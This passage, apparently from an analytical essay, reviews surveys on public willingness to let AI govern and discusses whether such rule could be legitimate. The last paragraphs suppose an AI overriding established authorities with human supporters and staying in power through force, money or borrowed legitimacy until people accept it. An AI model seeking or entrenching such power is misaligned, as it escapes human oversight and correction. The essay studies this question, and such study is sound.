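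People often attribute the support that does exist to dissatisfaction with politicians. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* quotes Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, saying that young people are so disillusioned that they would hand control to AI. Pickering and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation well, because people in Japan who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI make political decisions, and trust in government made no clear difference in the UK. Their samples included older people, though, so disillusionment may still explain the views of some young Americans.

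The Global Dialogues come closest to testing Estlund's distinction between knowing best and being the boss. In the ninth round, 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. Yet in a question based on the premise that AI was more accurate than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many supported the explanation that people should decide because they are the ones affected. Evidently, many respondents do not think competence gives an AI the right to rule.

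Only 3.7% of respondents wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, but this is weaker evidence against AI leadership than it seems, because only 8.4% wanted a human to do so. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helped people understand the issues while they decided for themselves. The respondents were also not typical of the world's population, since they had reliable internet access and 67% were under 35.

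People who trust chatbots do not necessarily support AI government either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people in its 2025 surveys trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, while 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them. (The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for the second question, which may be a mix-up.) That review also reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This minority is large enough to matter if an AI ever tried this with the help of human supporters.

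None of these surveys measures legitimacy directly, because respondents were asked whether they would choose an AI government, not whether they would feel bound to obey one. The answers can differ, since voters often accept that a candidate they opposed has won the right to govern. Someone who likes the idea of an AI lawmaker might also reject its authority if it raised their taxes.

Opinions could also change once an AI was in power. Hume thought that people come to believe in a government's right to rule because it is old. Citizens who grew up under a competent AI might accept its authority as normal, even if most of their parents had opposed it. The AI would need enough force, money or borrowed legitimacy to stay in power until that happened.
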